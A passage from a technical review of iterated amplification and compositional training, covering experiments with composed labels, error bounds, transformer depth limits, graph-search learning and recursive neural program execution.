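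How far a model generalizes beyond its training range varies between setups and is hard to predict. Composing labels from sub-answers requires reliable answers only at sizes the model has already learned.

### Unreliable sub-answers

To see how much the starting model matters, Shin and colleagues stopped the initial training on single rooms at seven different points and ran the same twelve rounds from each. Five of them are shown here:

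| One-room accuracy at the start | Wrong labels for 2 rooms | Wrong labels for 13 rooms |
|---|---|---|
| 58.3% | 68.3% | 93.7% |
| 79.9% | 38.1% | 77.1% |
| 90.4% | 17.5% | 48.5% |
| 95.0% | 10.3% | 32.2% |
| 99.4% | 1.2% | 4.7% |

A model that started with 79.9% accuracy on single rooms ended with an average accuracy of 19.4% on 2 to 13 rooms, while the model that started at 99.4% reached 80.9%. Every wrong label contained at least one wrong route through a room, as it must when the rule is valid. The two-room figures also closely fit the formula for independent errors. The first model got 21.4% of the rooms in its two-room labels wrong, which would make 38.2% of those labels wrong if the errors were independent.

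In the main run, 93.8% of the labels for the largest grids (13 rooms) were correct, but the final model solved only 47% of these grids. They appeared only in the last round, so more training might have narrowed the gap.

### Carries between blocks

To add 1133 and 2244 in blocks of two digits, the model computes 11 + 22 = 33 and 33 + 44 = 77. The rule for combining the block sums is to write them side by side, which gives the correct answer, 3377. For 1160 + 2245, the block sums are 11 + 22 = 33 and 60 + 45 = 105. Both are right, but the same rule gives 33105, and the true sum is 3405. The 1 in 105 should have been carried into the first block.

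Correct sub-answers combine into wrong or incomplete labels more often for longer numbers, which have more boundaries between blocks. Without a filter, 38% of the labels for the newest lengths were correct in the first round and 3.2% in the last. Bad sub-answers caused almost none of the errors. In the last round, 83.5% of all labels were wrong, and 83.3% would have been wrong even with perfect sub-answers. The model improved at first and then got worse, ending with an average of 33.5% on 8 to 23 digits.

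The filter discards a problem if any block sum other than the first has too many digits for its block. This check uses only the model's own block sums. With the filter, between 0.1% and 2.4% of the labels were wrong, depending on the round, and average accuracy rose to 93.7%.

The model solved most sums with a carry across a block boundary, even though the filter also removes all such sums from the training data. When Shin and colleagues cut the 8- to 23-digit test sums into blocks, only 23.3% had no carry across a boundary, far fewer than the model solved. The remaining training sums still contain carries inside blocks, and the model may have learned from these to carry at other positions. Shin and colleagues emphasized this result in the abstract of an earlier version, where they wrote that the usual limits of self-improvement "can be overcome" when a task has compositional structure, but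 they were more cautious in the later version.

The addition rule could also be repaired by shifting the first block sum two places before adding the second. This would give 3300 + 105 = 3405, and the rule would be valid for every pair of numbers. Shin and colleagues used the faulty rule to show the effects of such a fault. Both the repair and the filter depend on someone noticing that carries are the problem, which would be harder in a task where nobody can check the answers.

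### Answers that no label contains

The longest run in 01111 is four ones, and the longest run in 11200 is two ones. Joined, the strings form 0111111200, which has a run of six ones. The rule keeps the longer of the two original runs, so the label is a run of four.

A filter can discard pairs like this by checking whether the last symbol of the first string matches the first symbol of the second. Almost all the remaining labels are correct, but none contains a run longer than the longest one in the pieces. Since the pieces in later rounds come from the same process, no label ever contains a run longer than the longest one in the original training strings.

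Shin and colleagues tested the effect by building strings with a run across the midpoint and measuring how much longer that run was than the longest run in either half. Accuracy fell sharply as this difference grew and was close to zero at a difference of three, with or without the filter. Overall accuracy was still 97.6% because long runs are rare. In a string of 83 random digits, the chance of a run of six or more is less than one in a thousand.

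More rounds can't produce the missing answers, which have runs longer than five. Let *C* be the set of answers with runs of at most five. If every sub-answer is in *C*, every composed label is too. The model trains on those labels and produces more sub-answers in *C*, so the next round's labels are also in *C*. A stricter filter doesn't help either, since it can only remove labels.

Training also does little to push the model beyond *C*. Suppose all the labels are correct and a share *p* of them lies outside *C*. Shin and colleagues prove, under mild assumptions, that the best model that never answers outside *C* loses exactly *p* in training accuracy. If 0.1% of the labels are outside *C*, ignoring them lowers training accuracy by 0.1 percentage points. If none are, training cannot distinguish this model from a perfect one.

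*Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (2025) reports a similar limit in a two-step task with 50 possible values. On test cases outside the training data's coverage, accuracy stayed at chance, about one in 50, however long training continued.

The model handled the missing carries but not the missing runs, probably because a carry across a boundary works like the carries inside blocks that it had practiced. A run of six, however, requires an answer it had never been trained to give. Unlike a missing sub-question in the 2018 loop, this gap is in the answers.

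A programmer would solve this by asking for more information about each piece. If the model also output the number of ones at the end of 01111 (four) and at the start of 11200 (two), the rule could add them to get six. That rule would be valid for every pair of strings, but the model would have to learn to answer two more kinds of question.

### A bound on label errors

Shin and colleagues relate the different kinds of error with three quantities, all measured on the problems that pass the filter:

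- ρ (rho) is the share of composed labels that are wrong.
- ε (epsilon) is the share of labels with at least one wrong sub-answer.
- ξ (xi) is the share of labels that would be wrong even if every sub-answer were correct.

They prove that

ρ ≤ ε + ξ

If all the sub-answers are correct, only the rule can make the label wrong, and ξ counts those cases. Every other wrong label involves at least one wrong sub-answer, and ε counts those. In the grid task ξ is zero, so only better sub-answers can improve the labels. In unfiltered addition ε is tiny and ξ is large, so better sub-answers would make almost no difference.

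The bound holds however the errors are distributed. If ten sub-answers each fail on a different tenth of the problems, every label is wrong even though each sub-answer is right 90% of the time. If the errors were independent, 35% of the labels would be correct.

Composed labels are certain to be more accurate than direct ones if

ε + ξ < ρ_direct

where ρ_direct is the model's error rate when it answers the same problems directly. The comparison has to use the same problems, because a filter could otherwise make composed labels look better just by keeping the easy cases.

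Training on composed labels can make a model worse even when they are more accurate than direct labels. In unfiltered addition, the composed labels were more accurate in every round because the direct labels were all wrong, but the model still deteriorated. A second theorem therefore gives a condition under which training on composed labels is guaranteed to improve the model. With unlimited examples and perfect training, the new model's error rate is at most 2ρ, where ρ is the share of composed labels that are wrong. The true answers fit all but a share ρ of the labels, so the model that fits the labels best disagrees with at most that share. It can be wrong on those problems and on the ones where it reproduces a wrong label, and each group is at most a share ρ of the total. Improvement is certain if the current model's error rate is above 2(ε + ξ). Limited data and imperfect training add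 further terms.

This guarantee holds only if the network can represent the correct solution, and only for problems that the filter accepts. The theorem therefore doesn't cover sums with a carry across a block boundary. The model's success on those sums is an experimental finding, and the long runs show that it isn't assured.

### Shell commands and multi-step questions

Shin and colleagues also tried composed labels on two less artificial tasks. In the first, a 2-billion-parameter language model writes Bash pipelines, chains of text-processing commands in which each command works on the previous one's output. For "output the first 5 lines, then sort in descending order", the model writes `head -5` and `sort -r` separately, and the rule joins them into `head -5 | sort -r`. The model first learned 119 individual commands from correct examples. It then trained for three rounds, on pipelines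 of two, three and four commands.

The final model got 83% to 94% of pipelines right at each length from two to six commands, judged by running them on 24 test inputs. Training on direct labels got no more than 11% right at any length. Part of the gain came from learning the format, because the initial model answered about 70% of multi-step instructions with a single command. Later rounds helped most with the longest pipelines. Accuracy on six-command pipelines rose by 21 percentage points between the first round and the third, although training never included pipelines longer than four commands.

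The test pipelines were new as wholes, but between 83% and 99% of those with three to six commands contained a pair of neighboring commands from training. To test coverage more strictly, Shin and colleagues kept 30 commands out of all the training pipelines while the model continued to practice them individually:

| Test pipelines of 2–6 commands | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| All commands appeared in training pipelines | 88% |
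| One command did not | 73% |
| None of the commands did | 46% |

The model could still write each of the 30 commands correctly on its own, so the losses came from combining them. But 46% is far above the near-zero results with direct labels on these pipelines, so the model had learned something general about joining commands.

*Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues, 2026) found the same dependence on coverage with chains of string operations. Accuracy declined steadily as the operations' positions in the test chains moved away from their positions in training. The paper also found that models trained only on final outputs can appear to generalize when they don't. Different chains sometimes have the same overall effect, so a model can succeed on a new chain because it has learned an equivalent one. When no test chain had an equivalent in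 training, accuracy fell to nearly zero.

The second task uses MuSiQue, a collection of questions that take two to four steps to answer from a set of passages. MuSiQue's creators had already split each question into steps. One question is when the state where Michael Schwerner died became a right-to-work state. The model first finds where Schwerner died (Mississippi), then uses that answer to find the year (1954), which becomes the label for the original question. After three rounds, models trained on labels composed this way beat those trained on direct labels by 11 to 17 percentage points on average, depending on model size.

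These labels were much less accurate than those in the algorithmic tasks. In the first round, 45% were correct for the 2-billion-parameter model and 65% for the 9-billion-parameter model, compared with 29% and 53% of direct labels. Most errors occurred at the last step, where the model had to answer the original question from its earlier results. In the last round, 37% of the largest model's labels were correct even though at least one step differed from the reference answer. Some of those differences may have been only in wording, because the comparison did not accept alternative forms of a name.

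### Splitting at test time instead

Someone who can split every training problem into pieces may be able to split every test problem too. Shin and colleagues tried this approach on the test problems with the initial models, which had never trained on composed labels. The models answered the pieces of each problem, and the rule combined the answers.

| Test problems | Initial model with the split | Final model without it |
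|---|---|---|
| Grid navigation, 2–13 rooms | 88.6% | 80.9% |
| Bash, 2–6 commands | 94.9% | 88.1% |
| MuSiQue, 2 steps (9 billion parameters) | 63.4% | 59.2% |
| MuSiQue, 4 steps (9 billion parameters) | 43.9% | 51.5% |
| Addition, 8–23 digits | 23.2% | 93.7% |
| Longest run, 11–83 symbols | 87.9% | 97.6% |

Splitting usually worked better than training when the rule was always valid. Training worked clearly better when the rule sometimes failed, because splitting at test time repeats every fault in the rule, while the trained model had learned from filtered labels and could go beyond them.

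### A start for reinforcement learning

A model learns nothing from reinforcement learning if the grader rewards only correct final answers and every attempt fails. Shin and colleagues used composed labels to get past this problem. In their main example, the task is to apply five string operations in a row, such as inserting hyphens between letters or rotating the string. The initial model had learned chains of one and two operations.

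With reinforcement learning alone, the model never solved a five-operation problem, even after generating 80 million tokens (the units of text it writes). Shin and colleagues then briefly trained the initial model on 512 composed labels, only 77% of which were correct. This raised accuracy from zero to 11.5%, and reinforcement learning with half as many tokens as before raised it to 19.2%. In a second task, writing Python programs that chain three functions, the model reached 54.3% with reinforcement learning alone. When it was trained on composed labels first, it reached 55.6% with half as many tokens.

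The labels can be imperfect here because they only have to make correct attempts common enough for the grader to find. But the grader needs true answers or reliable tests, so this use doesn't suit problems that nobody can check. Splitting at test time was also much more accurate in both tasks, at 77.3% for strings and 92.2% for Python.

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, isolated the same obstacle with two operations on five-digit strings. Three small language models learned each operation almost perfectly but solved none of the test problems that combined them. Reinforcement learning alone did not improve two of the models. After they were given 100 correct examples of combined operations, it raised their accuracy from about 5% to between 31% and 45%. The third model improved to 48% without such examples. Beforehand, it had solved only 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once, so reinforcement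 learning can work even when early successes are very rare.

Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, likewise found that reinforcement learning extended a model to chains of three to five arithmetic problems only if its earlier training had included chains of two. Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, trained a model to combine memorized facts with facts from a text. Supervised training on combined questions gave 90% accuracy on familiar patterns but 18% on questions with unfamiliar relations, and reinforcement learning then added very little. Training the two skills separately before reinforcement learning generalized better. The two papers' results are compatible despite their apparent disagreement, because the separately trained model already answered 24% to 35% of the combined questions correctly and so had plenty of successes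 to learn from. Together, the results suggest keeping the training on composed labels short.

It is less clear whether a model that has learned short combinations can handle longer ones. *Composition-RL* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on pairs of linked problems raised a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on chains of three from 40% to 69%. Ma and Anand (2026), in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, trained models to write programs that transform grids and found almost no transfer from short programs to longer ones. Examples of two-step programs helped only if no single step had the same effect. Flipping a grid both horizontally and vertically fails this test, because a half turn gives the same result. Even with two-step examples that passed, models succeeded on only about 1% of three-step programs, and reinforcement learning didn't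 raise that rate.

The difference is probably due partly to how much of the split the model receives. Ma and Anand's models saw only examples of inputs and outputs and had to work out the steps themselves. The Bash instructions listed every step in order. Shin and colleagues supplied the split and the composition rule in all of their tasks, and they leave open how a model could find and check these on its own.

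## What a network can learn and compute in a single pass

Distillation can fail even when every label is correct. The network may be unable to compute the answer in a single pass with any weights, or training may not find weights that work.

### Trees too large for one call

Recursion can solve extremely hard problems with simple rules. Suppose a game lasts *n* moves, has no draws, and always gives the player to move two options. To find out whether that player can force a win, a decomposer asks, for each of the two possible next positions, whether the opponent can force a win from there. If the answer is no for at least one, the player can win. Each step is easy, but a game of 100 moves can go about 10^30 different ways.

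Trees like this one, whose depth grows polynomially with the size of the problem, can decide any problem in PSPACE, the class of yes-or-no problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. A single pass does only a polynomial amount of work unless the network is exponentially large. If one pass through a network of polynomial size could always replace the whole tree, a polynomial amount of work would be enough even for problems on which the tree does an exponential amount. Few computer scientists believe this is possible, but nobody has proved that it isn't.

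Evans and colleagues use 384 × 19 to illustrate a problem with distillation. They write that a small, simple network cannot learn to multiply large integers in one call, even if it trains on correct products, and that training it on its own answers generally makes learning even harder. They add that a better model would not remove the problem, because an exponential tree of calls does not in general fit into one call.

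The game is a better example than multiplication of an exponential tree that probably has no short equivalent. Splitting the product of two *n*-digit numbers all the way down gives *n*² single-digit products, so two 100-digit numbers need 10,000 of them. The number of calls therefore grows quadratically rather than exponentially, and no product depends on another. The main obstacle with multiplication is learning.

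Evans and colleagues answer their own objection by arguing that an imperfect copy can still be useful. Their example is AlphaZero, which compresses an exponentially large game tree into one network. The network doesn't play perfect chess or Go, but it plays impressively by human standards, and even better when it searches. This argument works better for games than for arithmetic. A move can be good without being the best, but a product with one wrong digit is wrong, and iterated amplification may then use that product to compute the training label for a larger problem.

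### What a fixed number of layers can compute

To find out what a transformer can compute in one pass, researchers compare it with circuits made of threshold gates. A threshold gate counts how many of its inputs are 1 and outputs 1 if the count reaches a set number. The class TC0 contains the problems that these circuits can solve when the number of layers stays fixed as the input gets longer and the number of gates grows only polynomially. TC0 circuits are good at problems that can be solved by counting in parallel, such as adding a long list of numbers or multiplying two numbers with many digits.

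Earlier proofs showed that a transformer with a fixed number of layers cannot solve anything outside TC0. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, discuss two kinds of problem that probably lie outside it. The first is graph connectivity, which asks whether a path leads from one given vertex to another. The second is tracking a state through a long series of changes, such as finding the combined effect of a long list of permutations of five elements. There is no complete proof that these problems lie outside TC0, but if they were inside it, some complexity classes that researchers widely believe to be different would be the same.

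Making the network wider doesn't remove this limit. Merrill and Sabharwal show that a fixed-depth transformer stays within TC0 even if its width grows polynomially with input length. A chain of thought doesn't help either if the number of steps grows only logarithmically with input length.

All of this concerns inputs of unlimited size. A transformer with enough layers can solve connectivity for graphs of up to 64 vertices, so the important question is how many layers it needs.

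### Doubling the reach

The number of layers can be surprisingly small, because a network can apply the midpoint rule for shortest paths to all pairs of vertices at once. Let *B*ₗ(*i*, *j*) mean that a path of at most 2^*l* edges leads from *i* to *j*. The list of edges gives *B*₀ directly. Each further round uses the rule

*B*ₗ₊₁(*i*, *j*) is true if, for some vertex *k*, *B*ₗ(*i*, *k*) and *B*ₗ(*k*, *j*) are both true

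Every round doubles the length of the paths the network can detect. After six rounds, it can detect paths of up to 64 edges, which is longer than any shortest path in a 64-vertex graph. Merrill and Sabharwal prove that a transformer can carry out this procedure with 18 layers plus two for each doubling. A network with 32 layers could handle graphs with 128 vertices, and one with 80 layers could handle 2.1 billion.

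The construction also needs *n*³ blank positions in the input to hold intermediate results, which is about two million for 128 vertices and about 10^28 for 2.1 billion. Nobody could build the larger network, but the proof shows that depth need not be the obstacle.

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, reach a similar conclusion by treating a transformer as a group of computers with small memories, which exchange messages once per layer. They prove that a number of layers proportional to log *D* is enough to find which vertices of a graph are connected, if no two connected vertices are more than *D* edges apart. Networks of limited width probably can't do it with fewer, though the proof assumes that such computers need about log *N* rounds of messages to tell one ring of *N* vertices from two rings of *N*/2.

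They also tested the idea by training networks on a task that seems to require sequential steps. The network reads a string of letters and makes a series of hops. In the first hop, it finds the previous occurrence of the last letter and moves to the letter after it. In `baebcabebdea`, the last letter is `a`, and the letter after the previous `a` is `b`. A second hop from that `b` leads to `c`. Sanford and colleagues prove that a network can make *k* hops with ⌊log₂ *k*⌋ + 2 layers, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down.

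Small trained transformers closely followed the formula. Those with four layers did well on up to 4 hops, those with five on up to 8, and those with six on up to 16. Their attention patterns also matched the intermediate results that the proof uses, so they seem to have learned much the same method.

Merrill and Sabharwal did a similar experiment with lists of permutations of five elements. They trained networks of different sizes on 100 million lists and measured how far into a list each network stayed at least 95% accurate. They fitted a line to the results, which puts this length at about 23 permutations for a network with 6 layers and about 310 for one with 24. Doubling the length takes about five more layers, while doubling the width adds only about seven permutations.

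### Depth in the 2018 tasks

None of this work discusses the five tasks on which Christiano and colleagues tested iterated amplification, but its results allow a rough calculation. The table compares the longest chain of splits H might need with what a network could do instead.

| Task | Levels of splitting | What a network could do instead |
|---|---|---|
| Wildcard search | 6 | Add all the matching values at once |
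| Permutation powering | 5 | Five or six doublings |
| Union find | Up to 7 in a tree of eight vertices | About three doublings |
| Shortest path | Up to 63 | About six doublings |
| Sequential assignments | Up to 56 | No known shortcut in general |

Since 64 is 2^6, about six doublings cover even the longest possible path, and the network used six of its nine layers to read the context. The depth looks about right, but this is weak evidence because one doubling need not take one layer. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction would need 30 layers for 64 vertices, and most of the paths in the experiment were probably short.

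A network can do wildcard search in a single pass, although the recursion makes the task look more sequential. The values are all in the input, and because addition doesn't depend on order, the network can add up the matching ones without a chain of steps.

Sequential assignments is the opposite case. When each variable is a function of two earlier ones, finding the value of the last is a form of circuit evaluation. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that even logarithmic depth is not enough for this, unless parallel computers can dramatically speed up every problem solvable in polynomial time. X still learned the task, probably because the random definitions rarely contained long chains.

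A network with a fixed number of layers must also fail on tasks that need doubling once the inputs are large enough. A path of a million edges takes about 20 doublings, and a network with too few layers to compute them will fail even if it is trained on better labels.

### Why intermediate answers help

Even when suitable weights exist, a network may be unable to learn them from questions and final answers alone. Suppose it sees strings of 40 binary digits and has to say whether the number of ones in 20 particular positions is even or odd, without being told which positions count. If it guesses which positions count and is wrong about only one of the 40, its answers are still correct on exactly half of all strings. Training improves a network by small steps, but here accuracy stays at chance until the guess is right about every position.

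The network has enough data, since a program that solves equations could work out the positions from about 50 examples. The problem is that the network gets no signal that it is getting closer.

This practically impossible problem becomes easy if each example also shows the running answer after every digit. That answer changes only when the digit is a 1 in a position that counts, so the network can learn about each position separately.

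Intermediate answers can also come from separate, shorter problems. Wang and colleagues proved that long chains of permutations are far easier to learn when the training data also includes short ones. Iterated amplification helps the learner in the same way, because X also trains on the sub-questions.

The experiments on depth included this kind of help too. Sanford and colleagues trained each network on a mixture of all hop counts from 0 to 16, and Merrill and Sabharwal gave the correct combined permutation after every item in the list. Their results show what networks of a given depth can learn with intermediate answers, but not whether the same networks would have learned from the longest problems alone.

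### How many labels recursion can save

In *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II*, Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues (2026) calculate how much a learner can save by splitting problems. They study a system that reads a sequence of symbols and changes its state after each one, according to a rule the learner doesn't know. The learner has to predict the state after *T* symbols. For example, each symbol can be a permutation, and the state is the combination of all the permutations read so far.

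The learner can ask an oracle for the correct state at the end of any sequence, long or short, and each query costs one unit. If it asks for every intermediate state in its training sequences, the number of queries grows in proportion to *T*. Asking only for the final states doesn't avoid this, because in the worst case the learner then needs a number of sequences proportional to *T*. The recursive algorithm that Rajaraman and colleagues propose, called AutoLearn, needs only about

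2^Õ(√log *T*)

queries, multiplied by a factor for the complexity of the rule and the accuracy required. The Õ hides constants and smaller factors. This quantity grows more slowly than any fixed power of *T*, such as its square root or its tenth root.

For *T* = 65,536, AutoLearn splits each sequence into 16 pieces of 4,096 symbols. It splits each of those into 16 pieces of 256, then each of those into 16 pieces of 16, and finally into single steps. It trains models only on single steps, then chains them together to handle longer and longer pieces.

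Splitting a task into pieces would not by itself reduce the number of queries needed, because errors add up. If a model is wrong on 1 in 64 pieces, a chain of 16 pieces can be wrong a quarter of the time. A chain of 65,536 single steps would need a model with almost no errors, and training such a model would take as many queries as labelling every state.

AutoLearn solves this with boosting, a standard way to combine several mediocre models into one good one. Each new model is trained mainly on the problems that the earlier ones got wrong, and then all of them vote. The number of models grows only with the logarithm of the accuracy required. Because AutoLearn does this at every level, errors build up over only 16 pieces before a vote reduces them again. Christiano's reliability amplification also alternates between extending a system and making it more reliable, but AutoLearn can use correct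 labels to find where its models fail.

The theorem depends on several strong assumptions:

- The rule is deterministic and stays the same at every step.
- The learner starts with a set of candidate rules that includes the true one.
- The model it trains predicts each new state from only the current state and the next symbol. This rules out transformers, which can attend to everything that came before, although a state may be a whole block of text.
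- The oracle never makes a mistake, even about states in the middle of a long computation.

Iterated amplification has no such oracle beyond its lookups, so the theorem does not cover models that make their own labels. AutoLearn reduces the need for labels, but its finished model still uses recursion. It runs its short-range models one after another and takes votes among them instead of answering in a single pass.

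In a second version of the problem, a checker replaces the oracle and only reports whether a proposed state is correct. The learner starts from a model that can solve short blocks. If that model gets each block right half the time, it gets 20 blocks in a row right about once in a million attempts, so reinforcement learning on full-length problems would almost never produce a reward. With a recursive curriculum, the amount of training needed depends instead on the model's success rate on single blocks. Shin and colleagues got past the same obstacle of rare rewards with a small number of composed labels, but here the checker must be able to check intermediate states as well as final ones.

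### Graph search or shortcuts

Theorems about depth show that a transformer could search a graph properly, but whether it learns a real search procedure in training depends heavily on the data and on whether it is allowed to write out its steps.

The newest result is from Ma and Sojoudi (2026), who study depth-first search in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*. Depth-first search follows edges until it reaches a dead end, then goes back to try another branch. The network writes down each vertex it visits, so a single pass only has to choose the next one.

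Two layers are enough for this. The first layer records at the end of each edge where that edge starts. The second layer can then find the edges that start at the current vertex and exclude those that lead to vertices already visited. A single-layer network would have to be far wider, and for graphs with many edges its size would grow with the square of the number of vertices.

Ma and Sojoudi also prove that training can find these weights and that the trained network works on graphs it has never seen. The proof covers an idealized form of training on carefully chosen examples, so it doesn't establish how ordinary training would behave. Each example shows the whole search, including the dead ends, which gives the network a correct intermediate answer at every step.

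More layers would let the network look ahead before it chooses. With *k* ≥ 3 layers, it can take into account whether the target lies within 1 + 2^(*k*−3) steps, which is 2 steps for three layers, 9 for six and 65 for nine. This distance grows by the same doubling as before, but here Ma and Sojoudi prove only that suitable weights exist.

A network that has to answer in one pass may learn a much cruder method. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer transformers to say which pairs of vertices in a graph are connected. The training graphs had 20 vertices and random edges, and each vertex averaged about 1.5 neighbors. The networks almost always got every pair right on new graphs of this kind. They almost never did on graphs made of two separate ten-vertex chains, or of two separate ten-vertex groups in which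 every vertex is joined to every other, and adding layers didn't help.

To explain this, Ye and colleagues analyzed a simplified transformer in which each layer triples the reach instead of doubling it, because attention multiplies three versions of the layer's input together. If the input records which vertices are one edge apart, the output can record which are up to three apart, and the next layer extends this to nine. A network with *L* layers can therefore answer correctly for every graph in which connected vertices are at most 3^*L* edges apart. They also prove that a network with no negative weights must fail on some graph in which two connected vertices are 3^*L* + 1 edges apart. By this count, four layers would be enough for any graph of 64 vertices.

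Two layers can trace paths of up to nine edges, the length of a ten-vertex chain, so the networks should have been able to handle these chains. They failed because of the training data. When two connected vertices are more than nine edges apart, the proper method wrongly reports that they are unconnected. A shortcut that predicts a connection whenever both vertices have many neighbors often gets such pairs right, so training strengthens the shortcut if the data contain enough of these pairs. In the two fully joined groups, every vertex has nine neighbors, so the shortcut predicts that all the vertices are connected, even those in different groups.

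A network can therefore learn the wrong method from correct labels if the problems are too hard for it. When Ye and colleagues trained only on graphs within the network's capacity, both the simplified and the standard transformers learned the right method. The researchers could select these graphs because they knew that capacity exactly, which is rarely possible for less tidy tasks.

This is a concern for iterated amplification, whose labels get harder as training goes on. The 2018 curriculum kept the problems small until X agreed with at least 85% of its labels, but a network could reach that level with a shortcut that works on typical graphs. The test graphs came from the same random process as the training graphs, so the test would not have exposed the shortcut. X had to give exact distances, which are harder to guess from the number of neighbors than a yes-or-no answer, so it probably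 learned something better than that shortcut, but Christiano and colleagues report no tests on unusual graphs such as long chains.

Saparov and colleagues (2024) report in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* that small transformers learned to search when trained on the right mix of graphs. The networks computed the set of vertices reachable from each vertex, working on all vertices in parallel and enlarging every set with each layer. But training became harder as the graphs grew, and adding parameters didn't solve this.

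Letting the networks write out their search didn't solve the problem either, which seems to conflict with Ma and Sojoudi's proof. The results probably differ because Ma and Sojoudi chose the data and the form of training so that they could prove success, while a standard training run has no such guarantee.

### Splitting only when the network is unsure

Evans and colleagues point out that iterated amplification produces both a fast method, which makes one call to the model, and a slower, usually more accurate method, which splits the problem. The model could answer directly when it is confident and split the problem when it isn't. If splitting takes ten extra calls and a tenth of the problems need it, the average is two calls per problem.

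The system needs a way to decide when to split a problem into parts. Evans and colleagues suggest solving every training problem both directly and by splitting it, so that the model can learn when splitting is worth the extra time. The decision could instead depend on the model's confidence in its direct answer. This requires a calibrated model, one that is right about 90% of the time when it reports 90% confidence. Neural networks are often badly calibrated at first, though a simple adjustment after training can help a lot. AlphaZero made no such decision and used a fixed share of its remaining time on each move.

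The same decision could save work during training. If the model already answers one type of question perfectly, there is no reason to keep splitting those questions to make labels.

Falling back on splitting when a network is unsure doesn't help when the network is confidently wrong. The networks that Ye and colleagues trained on random graphs were almost perfect on familiar graphs, so calibrating them on those graphs would probably not have revealed their errors on the two chains. The slow method also needs a way to split the problem each time someone uses the model, and it repeats any fault in the composition rule, as it did in Shin and colleagues' addition task.

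## Networks trained to execute recursive programs

A network that runs recursively avoids the depth limit of a single pass, because each pass only has to choose the next small step. But one wrong step can make the answer wrong, and adding two 5,000-digit numbers on paper takes tens of thousands of steps.

### The Neural Programmer-Interpreter

*Neural Programmer-Interpreters* (Reed and de Freitas, 2015) introduced NPI, the design that Cai and colleagues later made recursive. Its core is a controller, a recurrent neural network that updates an internal memory at every step. The same controller runs every program, using a learned list of numbers that identifies the current program.

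The controller also receives a small part of its environment. For addition, the environment is a scratch pad with four rows, two for the numbers being added, one for the carries and one for the answer. A pointer marks one position in each row, and the controller reads only the four symbols at those positions. It then picks the next program to call and estimates whether the current program is finished.

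- If it picks a basic action, such as writing a digit or moving a pointer, the environment carries it out.
- If it picks a sub-program, the system saves the controller's memory on a call stack, clears the memory and starts the sub-program.
- When a program finishes, the system takes the most recently saved memory off the stack and the calling program continues.

To add 96 and 125, the main program, ADD, calls ADD1 on the last column. ADD1 writes a 1 (because 6 + 5 = 11) and calls CARRY, which writes a 1 in the carry row one column to the left. ADD then calls LSHIFT, which moves all four pointers left. Repeating these calls for the other two columns gives 221.

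The controller learns to predict each next step from execution traces, which record every call, action and return. After training on sums of up to 20 digits, it made no errors adding 3,000-digit numbers, the longest that Reed and de Freitas tried. It did less well at bubble sort, which sweeps through a list repeatedly, swapping neighbors that are in the wrong order. After training on 1,216 traces of sorting lists of up to 20 numbers, it began to fail at about 60 numbers, where its sweeps took the wrong number of steps.

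### Programs that call themselves

In these traces, ADD stays active for the whole sum, so its memory carries over from column to column and may come to depend on the length of the sum. Cai and colleagues kept the controller but changed the traces so that ADD calls itself after ADD1 and LSHIFT. Each new call starts with a blank memory and with the pointers already on the next column, so a long sum becomes a series of short, similar tasks. ADD stops when no digits are left.

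Every loop whose number of iterations depends on the input must be handled this way. Bubble sort has three such loops, which make the comparisons within a sweep, move the pointers back to the start, and repeat the sweeps.

They also trained networks on quicksort and topological sort. Quicksort picks one number, puts smaller numbers before it and larger ones after it, and sorts each side in the same way. Topological sort lists the vertices of a directed graph without cycles so that every edge leads from an earlier vertex to a later one. For topological sort, the recursive and non-recursive traces contain the same basic actions in the same order and differ only in how calls divide the work and where the memory resets.

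| Task | Training traces | Largest training problem |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 200 | 3 digits |
| Bubble sort | 100 | 2 numbers |
| Topological sort | 6 | 7 vertices |
| Quicksort | 4 | 5 numbers |

With this training, both versions added numbers of up to 5,000 digits and sorted graphs of up to 120 vertices without errors. The versions differed on the other two tasks, and on topological sort when the training data was a single trace of a five-vertex graph. The table shows accuracy on 30 random problems of each size:

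| Task | Size | Non-recursive | Recursive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bubble sort | 2 | 100% | 100% |
| Bubble sort | 3 | 6.7% | 100% |
| Bubble sort | 8 | 0% | 100% |
| Bubble sort | 90 | 0% | 100% |
| Quicksort | 7 | 100% | 100% |
| Quicksort | 11 | 73.3% | 100% |
| Quicksort | 20 | 30% | 100% |
| Quicksort | 70 | 0% | 100% |
| Topological sort (one trace) | 5 | 6.7% | 100% |
| Topological sort (one trace) | 8 | 0% | 100% |
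| Topological sort (one trace) | 70 | 0% | 100% |

Making only the outermost loop of bubble sort recursive barely helped. That version sorted 23% of three-number lists and none with eight.

The bubble sort comparison is slightly unfair to the non-recursive network, since training lists of two numbers contain almost no information about how long a sweep should be. But the accuracy of a variant trained on lists of six and seven numbers also fell sharply, from 86.7% at seven numbers to 6.7% at eight.

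Recursion also helped with addition when training data was scarce. After training on five single-digit sums, the recursive network could add long numbers whose columns all came from those sums, but the non-recursive network could not.

### A proof from finitely many tests

No amount of testing on long sums can cover every length, but the memory resets make a complete test possible. Each call to the recursive ADD starts from the same blank memory, reads symbols from a finite set and takes a limited number of steps. Only finitely many sequences of inputs can therefore occur within a call. Let *V* be the set of these sequences, *M*(*i*) the network's next step after sequence *i*, and *P*(*i*) the correct program's next step. Cai and colleagues check that

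*M*(*i*) = *P*(*i*) for every *i* in *V*

The rest follows by induction. If the network's first step is correct, the environment changes exactly as it would under the correct program, so the next input also belongs to a sequence in *V*. The network's next step is then correct too, and so on until the program stops. The checks cover both the base cases and the reduction rules.

The checks require a set of problems whose correct solutions produce every sequence in *V*. Addition needs 20,181 sums, which matches a simple count. Two neighboring columns contain four digits and may or may not receive a carry from the right, which gives 20,000 cases. The leftmost column adds 100 cases without an incoming carry and 81 with one, since longer numbers cannot start with a zero. Topological sort needs 73 graphs, while bubble sort and quicksort need one list of ten numbers each. All the networks passed,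 although the addition network had trained on only 200 sums.

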